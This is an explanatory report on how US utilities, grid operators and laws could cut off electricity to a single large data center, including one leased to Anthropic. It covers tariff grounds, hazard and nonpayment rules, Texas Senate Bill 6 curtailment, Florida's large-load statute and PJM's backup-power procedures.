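# Disconnecting a single electricity customer by tariff or court order

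## Who controls one customer's electricity supply

Disconnection means cutting off one customer's electricity for a reason specific to that customer, and keeping it off until the reason is gone. Utilities, the companies or public bodies that own the wires to a customer's site, routinely disconnect households that stop paying and shops with dangerous wiring. A utility needs a legal ground and usually has to give notice, but it does not need a blackout or a national emergency. In the United States, most of the rules on grounds and notice come from the states rather than the federal government.

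People who doubt that an AI system could do lasting harm often say that somebody would simply unplug it if it turned dangerous. Large AI systems run in data centers, so unplugging one means disconnecting an electricity customer, usually a company that can contest the decision, and cutting the power to its building or campus. The argument assumes that somebody may lawfully cut that power, that they can do it soon enough to matter, and that the machines will then stop. Do those assumptions hold for one data center? Even the last is uncertain, because data centers keep batteries and generators for power failures. Henry's *Large Load Risk* describes how a line fault in Northern Virginia on July 22, 2026, led data centers there to move roughly 3,000 megawatts (MW) of demand off the grid and onto backup power.

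### From the transmission line to the server

A house gets its power from distribution wires, the smaller lines that run out from a local substation. A big data center needs more power than those wires can carry. According to RMI's *Understanding Large Load Interconnection*, customers above roughly 20 MW require a direct connection to the transmission system, the high-voltage network that moves power around a region. In *Large Loads*, Meier, Wright and colleagues (2026) expect most growth over the next five years to come from data centers and other large customers, at 500 MW to 1.5 GW per site.

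The hardware at the connection varies by utility. Dominion Energy Virginia, whose territory includes much of the Northern Virginia data center cluster, sets out its design rules in *Facility Interconnection Requirements* (Winter, 2024). The company prefers to connect loads above 100 MW at 230 kilovolts (kV) and reserves its 500 kV lines for moving power in bulk. The typical design is a ring of four circuit breakers, which are switches that can interrupt a line's full current. Two points on the ring connect to transmission lines from different substations, and the other two feed the customer's two transformers. If one line fails, the other still supplies the customer.

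To disconnect the site, the utility has to isolate both transformers. Each sits between two breakers on the ring, and the utility has to open both breakers to isolate it. Dominion can generally serve a smaller site, below 100 MW and within a mile of a transmission line, from one tap off the line, although it also has a two-feed layout for customers of that size. A campus that grows in stages may end up with several connections, and anyone disconnecting it needs to know about all of them.

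Dominion owns the switching station, and the customer owns the transformers. Meier and colleagues describe a conventional data center in which transformers step the incoming power down to about 11 to 15 kV, a network distributes it through the building at that voltage, and more transformers lower it to around 400 volts for the server racks. Backup generators connect to the 11 to 15 kV network, on the customer's side of the utility's breakers, so those breakers cannot disconnect them.

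Whoever owns the equipment generally controls it. The utility's dispatchers operate the breakers in the switching station, and the data center's staff operate their own switchgear, which they can use to shut the building down at any time. Winter writes that Dominion keeps operational control of the interconnection breaker "in all scenarios", but in a passage about connecting power plants. For a customer that only consumes power, Dominion's ownership of the station is better evidence of its control. Above the utility there is usually a regional grid operator, such as PJM in Virginia or the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which directs the transmission system and can tell a utility to cut demand when the grid is in trouble. A judge or fire chief who wants the power cut has to get the utility or the data center to open a breaker.

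### The duty to serve

A utility could physically cut off a data center very quickly, but the law limits when it may do so. Most utilities hold a monopoly over the wires in their territory, and in return they have a duty to serve, which means they must supply any customer there who meets the published terms and must treat similar customers alike. A utility can drop a customer only on a ground its rules already list or on an order from someone with the authority to give one. It cannot do so just because it dislikes the customer's business or because its managers have read something alarming about it.

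In Texas, for example, the Public Utility Commission's *Substantive Rules Applicable to Electric Service Providers* (2020) list acceptable reasons to refuse service under one heading and insufficient grounds under another. A separate rule on disconnection has parts for cutoffs with notice, cutoffs without prior notice and cutoffs that the commission prohibits. Under the Texas Administrative Code, companies that only sell power may also refuse a customer for one or more specified reasons, such as an installation that they know to be hazardous. The permitted grounds mostly concern hazards, breaches of the terms and unpaid bills. A utility is in a weak position if its reason for cutting somebody off does not appear in its rules, even if the reason is excellent.

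Many of these conditions are in the tariff, the published rates and conditions of service that bind both the utility and the customer. A regulator (or, at a public utility, the board) has to approve the tariff. For most private utilities the regulator is the state's utility commission, which also hears customers' complaints. Under Texas rules, a customer of a utility that still both delivers and sells power can complain to the utility, ask for a review by a supervisor there, and then complain to the commission. A data center that objected to a cutoff could use a procedure like this as well as go to court.

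A customer drawing hundreds of megawatts will usually also sign a service agreement, an individual contract that often applies alongside the tariff. It can settle matters that general terms do not, such as who pays for a new substation or when the utility may interrupt supply. Dominion's technical requirements, for instance, apply except where a tariff or an agreement provides otherwise. The agreement may also add a ground for disconnection or promise more notice than the tariff gives. Because the parties often keep these contracts confidential, it is hard for outsiders to know exactly what a utility may do to a particular data center.

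### Investor-owned, municipal and cooperative utilities

Who approves the tariff depends on who owns the utility. A state commission regulates an investor-owned utility such as Dominion. A city owns a municipal utility, and the city council or a separate board sets its rates and rules. A cooperative belongs to its customers, who elect its board. State commissions tend to have much less say over municipal utilities and cooperatives, on the theory that voters or members can protect their own interests.

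Under the Texas Utilities Code's *Protections for Customers of Municipally Owned Utilities*, the governing body of a city utility adopts and enforces its own customer-protection rules, and that body or its designee resolves disputes over the utility's service. A data center on a city system would therefore take its complaint to the people who run the utility. A city can change its own service rules without first persuading a state commission, which in principle makes a new ground for disconnection easier to add. But a city utility is part of the government, so it is subject to constitutional limits that mostly do not apply to a private company.

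### The Texas split between retailer and wires company

In much of Texas, the company that sells a customer electricity does not own the wires. The state legislature separated the two businesses in 1999. According to the Public Utility Commission of Texas, the legislature reasoned that producing and selling electricity is not a monopoly that warrants regulation, but it did not extend that finding to transmission and distribution. Retail competition began in January 2002. A customer in a competitive area now buys energy from a retail electric provider, which sends the bill, while a separate, regulated transmission and distribution utility runs the lines. *Customer Protection Rules for Market Review* (2023), issued by Lubbock's city-owned utility, LP&L, accordingly defines electric service as delivery and metering combined with generation service from a retailer.

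Only the owner of the wires can turn the power off. The Public Utility Commission of Texas' *Disconnection of Service* (2007) assigns physical disconnection and reconnection solely to the transmission and distribution utility, the municipal utility or the cooperative. Unless the rule provides otherwise, the retailer is responsible for requesting the cutoff in accordance with the wires company's tariff. The Public Utility Commission of Texas' *Substantive Rules Applicable to Electric Service Providers* (2012) refer to that tariff's own sections on suspension and disconnection.

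In the market's early years, only two kinds of retailer could request disconnection of a home or small business: the one affiliated with the local wires company and the provider of last resort, which serves customers who have no other seller. The Public Utility Commission of Texas' *PUC Rulemaking to Revise Customer Protection Rules* (2004) extended this right to all retailers that met certain conditions, starting June 1, 2004. Consumer groups objected that no other state let competitive sellers disconnect people for nonpayment. The commission replied that in other states the local utility buys the sellers' unpaid bills and can disconnect customers itself. In Texas the retailer has to collect the debt, so it can have the power cut.

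A retailer can drop a customer without the power going off, a distinction that matters for large customers as well as the small ones covered by that order. Under the old rules, when an unaffiliated retailer dropped a customer for nonpayment, the affiliated retailer took over the account and the supply continued. An average of 12,971 customers a month were transferred this way in the second half of 2003. The commission also rejected a proposal for "hard disconnections", which would have required customers to pay off their debt to one retailer before signing up with another. Its later rules do include a switch-hold, which blocks a customer from changing retailers, in cases of meter tampering.

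The split also divides the duty to serve. In the 2004 order, the commission described retailers as essentially competitive suppliers and left an obligation to serve only with the providers of last resort and, until 2007, the affiliated retailers. Its rules separately list an obligation to provide transmission service. This suggests that a Texas data center that lost its retailer would mainly have a commercial problem, at least if another retailer would take the account. The site would go off the grid if it lost the wires company's service. The commission also noted that disconnection is slower than where one company does everything, because the retailer and the wires company have to exchange messages.

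### Disconnection, curtailment and rotating outages

News reports use "cutting the power" for several actions that rest on different legal authority, even when they involve the same breaker. If a Texas shop does not pay its bill, its retailer requests a cutoff and the wires company carries it out. This is a disconnection because the reason is the shop's own nonpayment, and the shop can end it by paying.

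Curtailment is a temporary reduction or interruption of a customer's supply because the grid is short of power or capacity. For example, Texas's Senate Bill 6, a 2025 law on large electricity users, requires data centers and other large, non-critical customers to accept curtailment during "firm load shed" events, when the grid operator must order cuts to demand it would normally serve, according to Utility Dive. The requirement applies to new large customers that connect on or after December 31, 2025, except critical industrial customers and critical natural gas facilities, according to Law360's *How New Law Transforms Large-Load Power Projects in Texas*.

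Inside Climate News' *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers* describes this as a "kill switch" that lets the grid operator disconnect data centers remotely. The name is a bit misleading for anyone worried about AI, because the trigger is extreme stress on the grid. Without that stress, the law would not help an official who wanted a data center off because of what its computers were doing. However, Foley & Lardner's *Senate Bill 6 Positions Texas to Better Manage Large Electrical Loads* explains that utilities must have curtailment equipment and protocols in place before they connect such a customer, so the means of cutting off the site will exist.

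In a rotating outage, utilities cut whole circuits in turn to spread a shortage, regardless of what the customers on them have done. In the February 2021 winter storm, ERCOT ordered Texas utilities to shed load, and many households went without power for far longer than a rotation is meant to last. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's grid reliability standards, requires the organizations that balance supply and demand or operate transmission to be able to shed load manually in an emergency. A data center with its own transmission connection is not on a neighborhood circuit, so a rotation may miss it unless planners include it. NERC's *Risk Mitigation for Emerging Large Loads* (2026), a non-binding guideline, advises transmission owners to consult on whether to include such sites, and recommends dividing a large site into blocks so that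 operators can disconnect part of it without shutting down the rest.

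## Grounds in utility rules: hazards, breaches and nonpayment

Ohio is a good state for seeing which grounds a utility could use against a data center, because it puts its exceptions to the duty to serve in one short list and has many data centers. AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff*, a web page for applicants, describes how the investor-owned utility lifted a moratorium on new requests and began working through its central Ohio queue.

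The Ohio Administrative Code's *Reasons for denial or disconnection of nonresidential service* allows a utility to disconnect a business "for only the following reasons" and lists thirteen, lettered A to M. A companion rule, *Notice of disconnection of nonresidential service*, sets how much warning the customer gets for only some of the thirteen. The table takes the notice requirements for others from related Ohio rules.

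| Ground | Reason | Warning before the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| A | The customer breaches its contract or the tariff | At least five calendar days after the postmark |
| B | Service to the customer violates federal, state or local law | No period in the rule |
| C | Tampering with utility property, or fraud to obtain service | None for tampering; a separate rule covers fraud |
| D | The customer's equipment or use of electricity harms service to others | No period in the rule |
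| E | A safety hazard exists | None |
| F | The customer or a landlord refuses access to utility equipment | At least five calendar days after the postmark |
| G | Nonpayment, including of a security deposit | At least five days |
| H | The customer has moved out and nobody has applied to take over | No period in the rule |
| I | Repairs | A warning before scheduled work of more than six hours |
| J | The customer asks for it | None needed |
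| K | A former customer with unpaid bills uses or requests service there | No period in the rule |
| L | An emergency may threaten people, the area or the electrical system | None |
| M | Other good cause | No period in the rule |

Several of these grounds would rarely matter to a running data center. Of the others, Ground A is the broadest, because it covers every condition in the contract and the tariff. AEP Ohio's current tariff (2026), for example, bars customers from adding load without the company's consent, or running their own generators in parallel with the grid without its written permission. A data center that did either could lose its supply within a week. The five-day notice period runs from the postmark, so a utility that mails the notice on a Friday can cut the power the following Wednesday, when the customer may have had the letter for only two days.

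Ground F covers only access to the utility's own equipment on the customer's property, such as meters, and does not give the utility a right to tour the server halls.

Ground D overlaps with other grounds. A data center whose equipment causes voltage swings for its neighbors is probably also breaching the tariff, in which case the utility would have to give five days' notice. If the swings are bad enough to be a hazard, it does not have to give notice. Ground B matters mainly when police or another authority reports illegal use.

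Ground M, which reads in full "for other good cause shown", is the obvious place for a reason that fits no other ground. The word "shown" suggests that the utility would have to justify the disconnection to somebody, most likely the commission after the customer complained. A careful utility would probably avoid using M for the first time against a customer with a large legal department.

In Ohio, a contract that the commission has approved under section 4905.31 of the Ohio Revised Code can also lengthen or shorten the notice periods for breach, refused access and nonpayment. This exception applies only to the duty to give notice. The rules would still let the utility act at once on a hazard, although it could presumably promise in the contract to telephone first.

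### Who decides that something is a hazard

Ohio's ground E applies when a safety hazard "exists", but the rule does not specify who decides whether one does. In practice, the utility has to make that decision and then defend it. Ground L gives the utility more discretion because the emergency need only be one that "may threaten" health, safety or the electrical system. The emergency also does not have to come from the customer's wiring.

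AEP Ohio's tariff gives the company some of the missing discretion. It makes the company the "sole judge" of whether a customer's apparatus is suitable and whether running it harms the company's service. It also allows the company to disconnect premises where unsafe conditions exist, and does not require an outside inspector's finding.

Other states use different tests. The Oklahoma Administrative Code's *Disconnection of service without notice* lets a utility cut off service when it "reasonably believes" this is necessary to correct a hazard to the consumer, the public or the utility's equipment. The 2007 rule of the Public Utility Commission of Texas requires a "known dangerous condition" and lets either the retailer or the wires company authorize the cutoff. The Oregon Administrative Rules' *Disconnection Procedures for All Commercial Electric and Gas Utility Customers* waive notice when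 unsafe facilities create "an emergency endangering life or property".

A utility engineer might see readings which suggest that a data center's transformer is about to fail before anyone has inspected it. In Oklahoma, the utility can disconnect the customer if it reasonably believes there is a danger, even if the transformer turns out to be fine. In Texas, the customer could argue that the engineer only suspected a danger and nobody knew of one. In Oregon, the dispute would be over whether the situation was an emergency. An Ohio utility would be safer citing L than E, because under E the customer could later argue that there had been no hazard. An engineer who fears an explosion will probably open the breaker regardless of the rule's wording, but the wording would matter in a lawsuit about a doubtful case.

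A utility that wrongly disconnects a customer has some protection from liability. AEP Ohio's tariff disclaims responsibility for losses that a disconnection causes, and for a customer's lost profits when the supply is interrupted. Under the same tariff, however, the commission's approval does not settle whether those limits are valid, and a court must decide. A big data center's losses could be large enough for a utility's lawyers to worry that a court would not uphold the limits.

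States require little explanation when a utility cuts off a customer without notice. In Oklahoma, the utility must make a good-faith effort to tell the customer the reason before or immediately upon the cutoff, by telephone, electronic message, personal contact or a note at the premises. The Texas rule, plainly written for apartment buildings, calls for a posted notice where reasonable, at the common entrance or on the front door of each affected home. Texas customers with "critical load industrial" status get more protection. According to Oncor, a wires company there, they qualify for notification of interruptions and suspensions under the wires company's tariff. Oregon requires a good-faith effort to reach somebody in person if the utility has to visit the site. Ohio's notice rule does not require an explanation in these cases.

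Under the Texas rule, a hazard is grounds for disconnection "for as long as the condition exists". Once the customer has fixed the problem, the retailer has 48 hours to request reconnection, and the wires company then has another 48 to carry it out. In Ohio, the utility has until the end of the next business day to restore service, but the customer has to establish that the hazard has gone. The Oklahoma and Oregon rules quoted here set no deadline for restoring service after a hazard.

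Texas cities set the rules for their own utilities, so the state's disconnection rule does not apply to CPS Energy in San Antonio, the Texas Observer reported in an article about household cutoffs. David Konisky of the Energy Justice Lab, which tracks disconnections, told the magazine that cities' extreme-weather policies can protect customers more or less than the state's. A data center in San Antonio would have to read the city's rules to learn how much warning it would get before a disconnection.

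None of the four states' hazard rules mentions what a customer's computers are doing, and it is an open question whether a dangerous computation could count as a hazard.

### The nonpayment clock

The Ohio Administrative Code's *Payment schedule and disconnection procedures for nonpayment by nonresidential customers* sets a separate timetable for nonpayment. A bill can fall due no earlier than 21 calendar days after its postmark. The utility must then mail a written notice at least five calendar days before it disconnects the customer, and it may disconnect only during normal business hours.

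If the utility mails a bill on Monday, January 4, 2027, the earliest possible due date is Monday, January 25. An unpaid bill is past due on Tuesday, January 26, and the utility can mail the disconnection notice that day. It could not sensibly mail the notice sooner, since the notice has to state the amount past due. Five calendar days later is Sunday, January 31, which is presumably outside normal business hours, so the first lawful cutoff is on Monday, February 1. That is four weeks after the bill was mailed, if the utility moves as fast as the rule allows.

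If the five days had ended on a Friday, the utility usually could not have cut off power after 12:30 p.m. that day. The rule forbids nonpayment cutoffs after that time if the utility does not regularly reconnect customers the next day, so that a customer who gets the money on Friday afternoon does not have to go without power until Monday.

The notice must include instructions for contacting the commission's staff with a complaint and an explanation of which unpaid charges can lead to disconnection. The utility cannot cut off distribution service over unpaid charges outside the tariff. In Ohio, a customer that does not pay a competitive energy seller may lose that seller's contract and return to the utility's standard offer, but losing the contract does not by itself disconnect the site from the grid.

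Other states require a little more notice. The 2007 Texas rule lets any retailer authorize the disconnection of a large business customer, but the notice cannot go out until the day after the bill is due, and the cutoff date must be at least ten days after that. Oregon requires five business days' notice, which the utility must serve in person or by first-class mail on both the customer and the customer's designated representative.

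### Billing disputes and reconnection

Under the Ohio Administrative Code, a customer can prevent disconnection for nonpayment by complaining to the commission, through its call center or in a formal filing. The complaint must "reasonably" assert a bona fide (genuine) dispute. In the meantime, the customer must pay either the undisputed part of the bill or the amount it paid for the same billing period a year earlier.

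For a household those two amounts will often be similar, but a data center that is still filling up with servers may have paid far less a year earlier. It might receive a $9 million bill for January 2027, dispute $2 million of it, and have paid $1 million for the same period in 2026. Because the rule uses the word "either", the data center could apparently hold off a cutoff by paying $1 million rather than $7 million. The commission might well object to that reading, and the dispute would still have to be genuine.

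This protection applies only to ground G. If the utility is acting on a tariff breach or a hazard, a complaint to the commission does not automatically keep the power on under these rules, and the customer would need an order from the commission or a court. Customers of city-owned utilities may also have a constitutional right to be heard. Texas similarly bars a retailer from disconnecting a customer over disputed charges until the retailer or the commission has determined whether they are accurate, but the bar covers only nonpayment.

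A disconnected customer can get its power back quickly. The Ohio Administrative Code's *Reconnection of nonresidential service* requires the utility to reconnect by the close of the next regular business day after the customer pays the arrears, any deposit and the reconnection charge, or shows that the condition that caused the cutoff no longer exists. In the example, a data center that lost power on Monday, February 1, and paid on Tuesday would have it back by the close of business on Wednesday. AEP Ohio promises to restore service the same day if the payment or proof of payment reaches its office by 12:30 p.m.

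The utility cannot require the customer to pay bills that are not yet past due, or debts on its other accounts in the same class, before restoring power. Nonpayment is therefore a poor ground for keeping a rich company offline, because the company can end the cutoff by paying the overdue bill. A cutoff for a hazard or breach may last longer, especially if the repair needs a part that takes months to arrive, but the utility still has to restore service once the customer has fixed the problem.

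### Collateral and default terms for large loads

Ordinary nonpayment rules expose a utility to large losses when the customer is very big. By the first lawful cutoff date in the Ohio example, the customer has not paid for a month of electricity and has used about four more weeks' worth that the utility has not yet collected for. Dinsmore's *Utility Companies Face Credit Risk from Bankruptcies of Crypto Miners* reports that Core Scientific, a cryptocurrency mining company, and its affiliates put their average monthly utility bills at more than $24.5 million when they filed for bankruptcy. Two months at that rate is more than $49 million.

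Utilities therefore ask for security in advance. AEP Ohio's data center tariff, which Ohio's commission adopted in July 2025, applies to new data center loads of more than 25 MW. The customer commits to a period of up to four years for building up its load, plus eight more years. Unless it has strong credit ratings and cash worth more than ten times the collateral, it must provide security equal to half of its minimum charges for the whole term, as a guarantee from a qualifying parent company, a bank letter of credit or cash. The largest technology companies may not have to post anything, while a newer developer may need a great deal of money.

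According to the company's summary, a customer with more than 75 MW of contract capacity pays each month for at least 57.5 MW plus all of its capacity above 75 MW, with this minimum capped at 85% of contract capacity. For a 300 MW site, the formula gives 282.5 MW, so the cap applies and the customer pays for at least 255 MW even if it uses almost nothing. A separate minimum, based on 85% of the customer's peak demand in the past 11 months, may apply instead if that peak was high enough.

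Under AEP Ohio's terms, disconnecting a customer neither ends the contract nor cancels the minimum charge, so a data center that stayed off for a month because of a breach would still owe most of its usual demand charges. This gives the customer a strong reason to fix the problem, and the utility loses less money by disconnecting than it would if it had to give up the whole bill. The utility can also disconnect a customer, on five days' written notice, for failing to maintain the security.

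The data center tariff also adds grounds for disconnection that ordinary businesses don't face. Customers must attest in writing that they will follow the company's technical operating requirements, which include a ban on cycling their load, intentionally or not, in ways that upset the grid's frequency. If AEP Ohio detects anything outside those requirements, it "has the right to disconnect". That sentence sets no notice period. A data center's computing can make its demand rise and fall, so this ground is more closely tied than most to what the machines are doing. But it forbids an electrical effect, so a site could still run any program at a steady load.

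If a customer exceeds its contract capacity by more than 1,000 kW, AEP Ohio may suspend service with the commission's approval. The company can still disconnect without that approval under the thirteen general grounds, so it would not have to wait for the commission if the excess was about to damage something.

The most unusual ground applies to mobile data centers. Before they receive service, these customers must swear, under penalty of perjury, that neither they nor their affiliates are acting for a foreign adversary as defined by federal rules. If AEP Ohio believes in good faith that the statement was false, it can disconnect the customer immediately, either permanently or until the customer supplies adequate proof. Ohio's commission has evidently been willing to let a utility disconnect at least a small class of customers for a national security reason.

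### A service agreement for a data center leased to Anthropic

Individual agreements can allow even faster disconnection. TeraWulf (2026), a data center developer, attached one to an energy plan submitted to Kentucky officials in August 2026. The agreement covers a 482 MW data center under construction at a former aluminum smelter in Hawesville. Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, has leased the data center for 20 years. The customer, a TeraWulf subsidiary, will buy power from Kenergy, a local cooperative, which will get it from Big Rivers, a larger cooperative that owns the transmission system. Kentucky's utility commission was still reviewing the agreement when TeraWulf submitted the plan.

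Bills are due on the 20th of each month. If the customer misses a payment or fails to maintain its collateral, Kenergy can discontinue service on ten calendar days' written notice. This notice period is longer than Ohio's five days, but the contract doesn't require 21 days between the postmark and the due date.

The customer must also provide security equal to twice its highest expected monthly bill, and either prepay for a year's capacity or provide security for that too. If its outstanding bills exceed the monthly security, the contract switches to emergency billing. Big Rivers then invoices the customer every day for the excess, and each invoice is due the next business day. If the money has not reached Kenergy's account by then, Kenergy may cut the power without further notice. A run of very high market prices could start this process, because the contract passes market costs directly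 to the customer.

Disputing the bill helps the customer less than it does in Ohio. For a monthly bill, the customer must raise the dispute by the due date and pay the undisputed amount. If the parties cannot agree within ten days, the disputed amount also becomes due, and the customer can ask the commission to resolve the dispute. Under emergency billing, the customer must pay disputed amounts immediately.

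The agreement also covers a "system disturbance", which exists if the customer's use of power directly causes a risk of harm to people, material damage, or substantial interference with the grid or with other customers. The specific examples are electrical, such as an imbalance of more than five percent between the three phases. Big Rivers decides whether there is a disturbance and who caused it. If the customer declines to fix the problem itself, the cooperatives must take "appropriate action to cure, correct or suppress" the disturbance at the customer's expense. The clause does not mention disconnection, although opening the breakers would suppress most disturbances.

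Any party can also terminate the contract on ten days' written notice while another is in default. A default can be a missed payment, a failure to perform a material duty after written notice, or a bankruptcy petition that a court does not dismiss within 60 days. Termination is more serious than a cutoff because paying the debt alone would not restore the customer's contract.

The contract's notice list includes TeraWulf's subsidiary and its outside lawyers but not Anthropic, whose lease TeraWulf announced months after the parties made the agreement. A tenant in that position depends on its landlord, or on a term in its lease, to learn that the power is about to go off. The cooperatives would not know much about Anthropic's work either. They have a right of access to the substation and the metering equipment but not to the data center, so they could measure the site's effect on the grid but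 could not see what it was computing.

The cooperatives also have good financial reasons to keep the site running. TeraWulf expects to pay Big Rivers more than $15 million a year on top of the cost of energy, plus more than $10 million for transmission. A utility with that much income from one customer will probably contact it several times before opening the five circuits that feed the site.

### Utilities that have cut off miners

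The clearest cases of utilities using these powers involve cryptocurrency miners, who run rooms full of computers as AI companies do, though usually on a smaller scale. In 2018 the public utility in Chelan County, Washington, was dealing with miners who had secretly set up in apartments and storage units. According to Northwest News Network's *Central Washington Utility in Pursuit of Rogue Bitcoin Miners* (2018), managers blamed some of them for power spikes and fire risk, and the utility's board told staff to take "all necessary steps" to find them and shut them down.

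Staff found them through their meters. KPQ, a local radio station, reported that one apartment in Wenatchee went from about 500 kilowatt-hours a month to more than 11,000, and that nobody was living there. In nearby Malaga, the utility told a homeowner that his mining operation was unauthorized and discussed legal service with him before disconnecting him, even though the operation was also a possible fire hazard. He kept mining until crews disconnected him.

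Security deposits can lead to long disputes rather than a quick cutoff. Coinmint, a cryptocurrency mining company, went to court to avoid paying a deposit of more than $1 million to the city-owned utility in Plattsburgh, New York, according to Electricity Forum's *Cryptocurrency firm in Plattsburgh fights $1 million electric charge*. Oklahoma's rule, by contrast, lets a utility disconnect a customer without notice for failing to post a deposit required as a condition of service.

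GAW Miners lost power to an entire data center in Purvis, Mississippi. Mississippi Power spent $49,335.20 on transformers and other equipment for the site and began serving it in mid-October 2014. In a later court filing reported by Cryptonewz (2015), the utility said it had shut off service in January 2015, several days before GAW's customers learned on January 30 that the mining had stopped. GAW had blamed the stoppage on unfavorable conditions and costs.

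Mississippi Power then sued for breach of contract, seeking $346,647.29 plus interest. Most or all of that was for unpaid power bills, so nonpayment was very likely the reason for the cutoff. CoinDesk (2015) reported in June that GAW had not responded and that the utility was asking for a default judgment. The cutoff had come about three and a half months after service began, and five months later the utility was still trying to collect.

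## Curtailment clauses and remote switches for large loads

Utilities can disconnect a customer for a hazard, a breach or an unpaid bill. Texas, Florida and PJM have recently developed rules for also interrupting large customers when the grid is short of power, even if those customers have done nothing wrong. To prepare for such a shortage, a utility needs equipment that can quickly disconnect a single large site. That equipment would also work when power is plentiful, so it matters whether the law would let anyone use it then.

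### What Texas Senate Bill 6 requires

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* contains three ways to reduce a data center's demand: compulsory curtailment, an order to switch to backup generators, and a paid service that customers join by choice. Press coverage tends not to distinguish between them.

Section 39.170(a) of the Texas Utilities Code covers compulsory curtailment. For customers connecting at transmission voltage, utilities must prepare equipment and a protocol in advance "to allow the load to be curtailed during firm load shed". The state's utility commission must have ERCOT ensure that utilities do this. City-owned utilities and cooperatives must also comply.

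This curtailment provision has no megawatt threshold; the law's 75 MW threshold applies to other provisions. Inside Climate News reported that the commission's chairman preferred to keep that threshold for the time being, and inferred that smaller customers would not face disconnection. Butler Snow's *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation*, a law firm's summary, interprets the curtailment provision as covering all non-critical loads served at transmission voltage, which fits the wording better. A 40 MW data center with its own transmission connection would therefore be covered.

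The exemption for critical industrial customers is unlikely to help many data centers. According to Inside Climate News, a customer qualifies as critical when an interruption would create a dangerous or life-threatening condition at its site. A data center that hosts software for hospitals or emergency services might not qualify, because the danger would be elsewhere. The provision covers only newly connected load, so a campus that keeps adding buildings could end up with only part of its load covered.

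In a shortage, ERCOT orders utilities to shed load, and the customer's utility carries out the cut at the site. The provision requires the utility to confer with the customer "to the extent feasible" but sets no minimum notice. It also does not require the utility to disconnect the whole site, so a protocol could leave part of a data center running.

The order to use backup generators comes from section 37.0561(e). It applies to new or expanded connections above 75 MW if the site has generators that can carry at least half of its demand and cannot export power to the grid. ERCOT sets a threshold, before or during an energy emergency alert, at which it may warn these customers of a possible order. It must then use all available market services except the fast reserves that hold the grid's frequency steady. After that, it may direct the utility to require the customer to run its generators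 or curtail its load.

A data center with enough generators could obey this order without turning off any servers. But the law does not exempt anyone from emissions limits, so a site whose air permit did not allow it to run its generators would presumably have to cut its demand instead.

The paid service is voluntary. ERCOT must buy demand reductions competitively from customers of at least 75 MW, for use when it anticipates an emergency. It must give participants at least 24 hours' notice, and they must stay curtailed until the alert ends or they can safely return. Inside Climate News reported that data center developers lobbied for 24 hours' notice before ERCOT could turn off their grid power. Under the enacted text, only customers in the paid service get that notice.

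Suppose a 300 MW data center with full backup generation connects in 2027, and ERCOT expects a shortage on a Tuesday evening in August. If the data center has joined the paid service, ERCOT notifies it by Monday evening. Otherwise, ERCOT may warn it on Tuesday and then, after running out of market services, order it to start its generators or cut its load. If the grid is still short, ERCOT can order firm load shed and the utility can open the site's breakers. By then the data center may already be running on its generators, leaving little grid demand to cut.

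The "kill switch" in press reports is the compulsory curtailment provision. The statute requires less than the name suggests. It makes the utility, not ERCOT, responsible for the protocol and the equipment, and it does not require the equipment to work remotely or give ERCOT direct control of it. Since a utility's dispatchers already operate the breakers at a large customer's connection, the new "switch" may often be an ordinary breaker with a written procedure for using it.

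### Where the Texas rules stand

The commission must write detailed rules for much of the law, and has worked on them through 2026. On March 12 it voted to publish a draft of 16 TAC §25.194, which sets the standards for connecting loads of 75 MW or more. According to Boldt's *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update*, the draft would impose substantial financial obligations and disclosure requirements on large customers. In June the commission approved a process for ERCOT to study projects of that size in batches, Utility Dive reported.

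Both measures mainly concern how a data center gets connected. The commission is handling other parts of the law in separate projects, listed in an unsigned post on Compute Law Blog. That post, which cites an April 2026 update from ERCOT, describes the connection standards as still under development. The March text is a proposal, so a data center's lawyers would need to check for a final version before relying on its details.

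The delay may matter for curtailment as well. The statute tells the commission to make ERCOT ensure that utilities prepare for curtailment, rather than directly ordering each utility to install a switch. A site that connected early in 2026 may therefore have done so before anyone had decided what its protocol should contain.

### Florida's public safety clause

Florida's law is less specific about equipment but covers more reasons for an interruption. The Florida Senate's *Large load tariffs for public electric utilities* (2026) sets out section 366.043 of the state's statutes, which covers customers that expect a monthly peak of 50 MW or more at one location. The peak is the highest average demand over any 15 minutes. Companies that share a site under a colocation agreement count together, and a customer cannot avoid the law by splitting its supply into smaller connections.

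Under subsection (6), no tariff, contract or utility policy for these customers may "prevent or otherwise hinder the curtailment or interruption of electric service" when the purpose is to ensure grid stability, to make wider outages less likely or less extensive, or to "ensure public safety during an emergency or other exceptional circumstance".

This wording preserves a utility's existing power to interrupt a customer. Suppose a developer persuades a utility to promise in its service agreement that it will never interrupt a data center. If the utility later cuts the supply to prevent a wider outage, the developer should not be able to use that promise to stop it. The utility would still need a ground for the interruption in its tariff or some other law, because the wording creates no new power. Subsection (6) does not require the utility to install a switch, and does not name an official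 who can tell it to act.

Florida already had rules for customers that accept a less secure supply. The Florida Public Service Commission defines interruptible service as service that a utility can limit or interrupt "either automatically or manually", at its own option and under the terms of the applicable tariff. A data center on such a tariff has agreed in advance to lose power at times. The new law also covers large customers that have not agreed to interruptions.

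The details depend on the tariffs that utilities had to file for the commission's approval by October 1, 2026. FSU College of Law's *Who Pays for the Grid?* predicts that the law will develop next in the approval proceedings. A utility could specify in its filing when it may interrupt a large customer's service for public safety and how much warning it will give. If it doesn't, a court may eventually have to decide what counts as an "exceptional circumstance".

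### PJM's 15-minute procedure

PJM runs the grid in 13 states and Washington, D.C. In an application to the US Department of Energy, PJM (2026) described two steps it had added to its emergency procedures in June for moving large customers off grid power. The first is a warning that it may need customers' backup generators, and the second calls on them. Once PJM calls on the generators, utilities are to help large customers bring their backup power online within 15 minutes. PJM can do this only when it has exhausted its generation and load management tools, and it would do so before reducing the grid's voltage or ordering utilities to cut off customers.

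The legal authority comes from temporary federal emergency orders. The Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026) describes one for June 30 to July 3. Large users in PJM's territory could therefore have received a 15-minute instruction during that week's heat wave. *PJM anticipates new peak demand record as heat wave tests power grid* (DiGangi, 2026) reported on July 2 that PJM had approval to curtail data centers "as a last resort".

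PJM does not rely entirely on customers to switch to backup power. In an earlier application, PJM (2026) asked for utilities to have express permission to disconnect data centers from the grid, which would automatically transfer them to backup power. *DOE Lets PJM Tap AI Data Center Backup Power During Heat Wave* (The Energy Mag, 2026) reports that, for the July heat wave, PJM told the Department of Energy that utilities might help by disconnecting customers where lawful. This qualification suggests PJM did not assume the federal order would settle every question of state law or contract.

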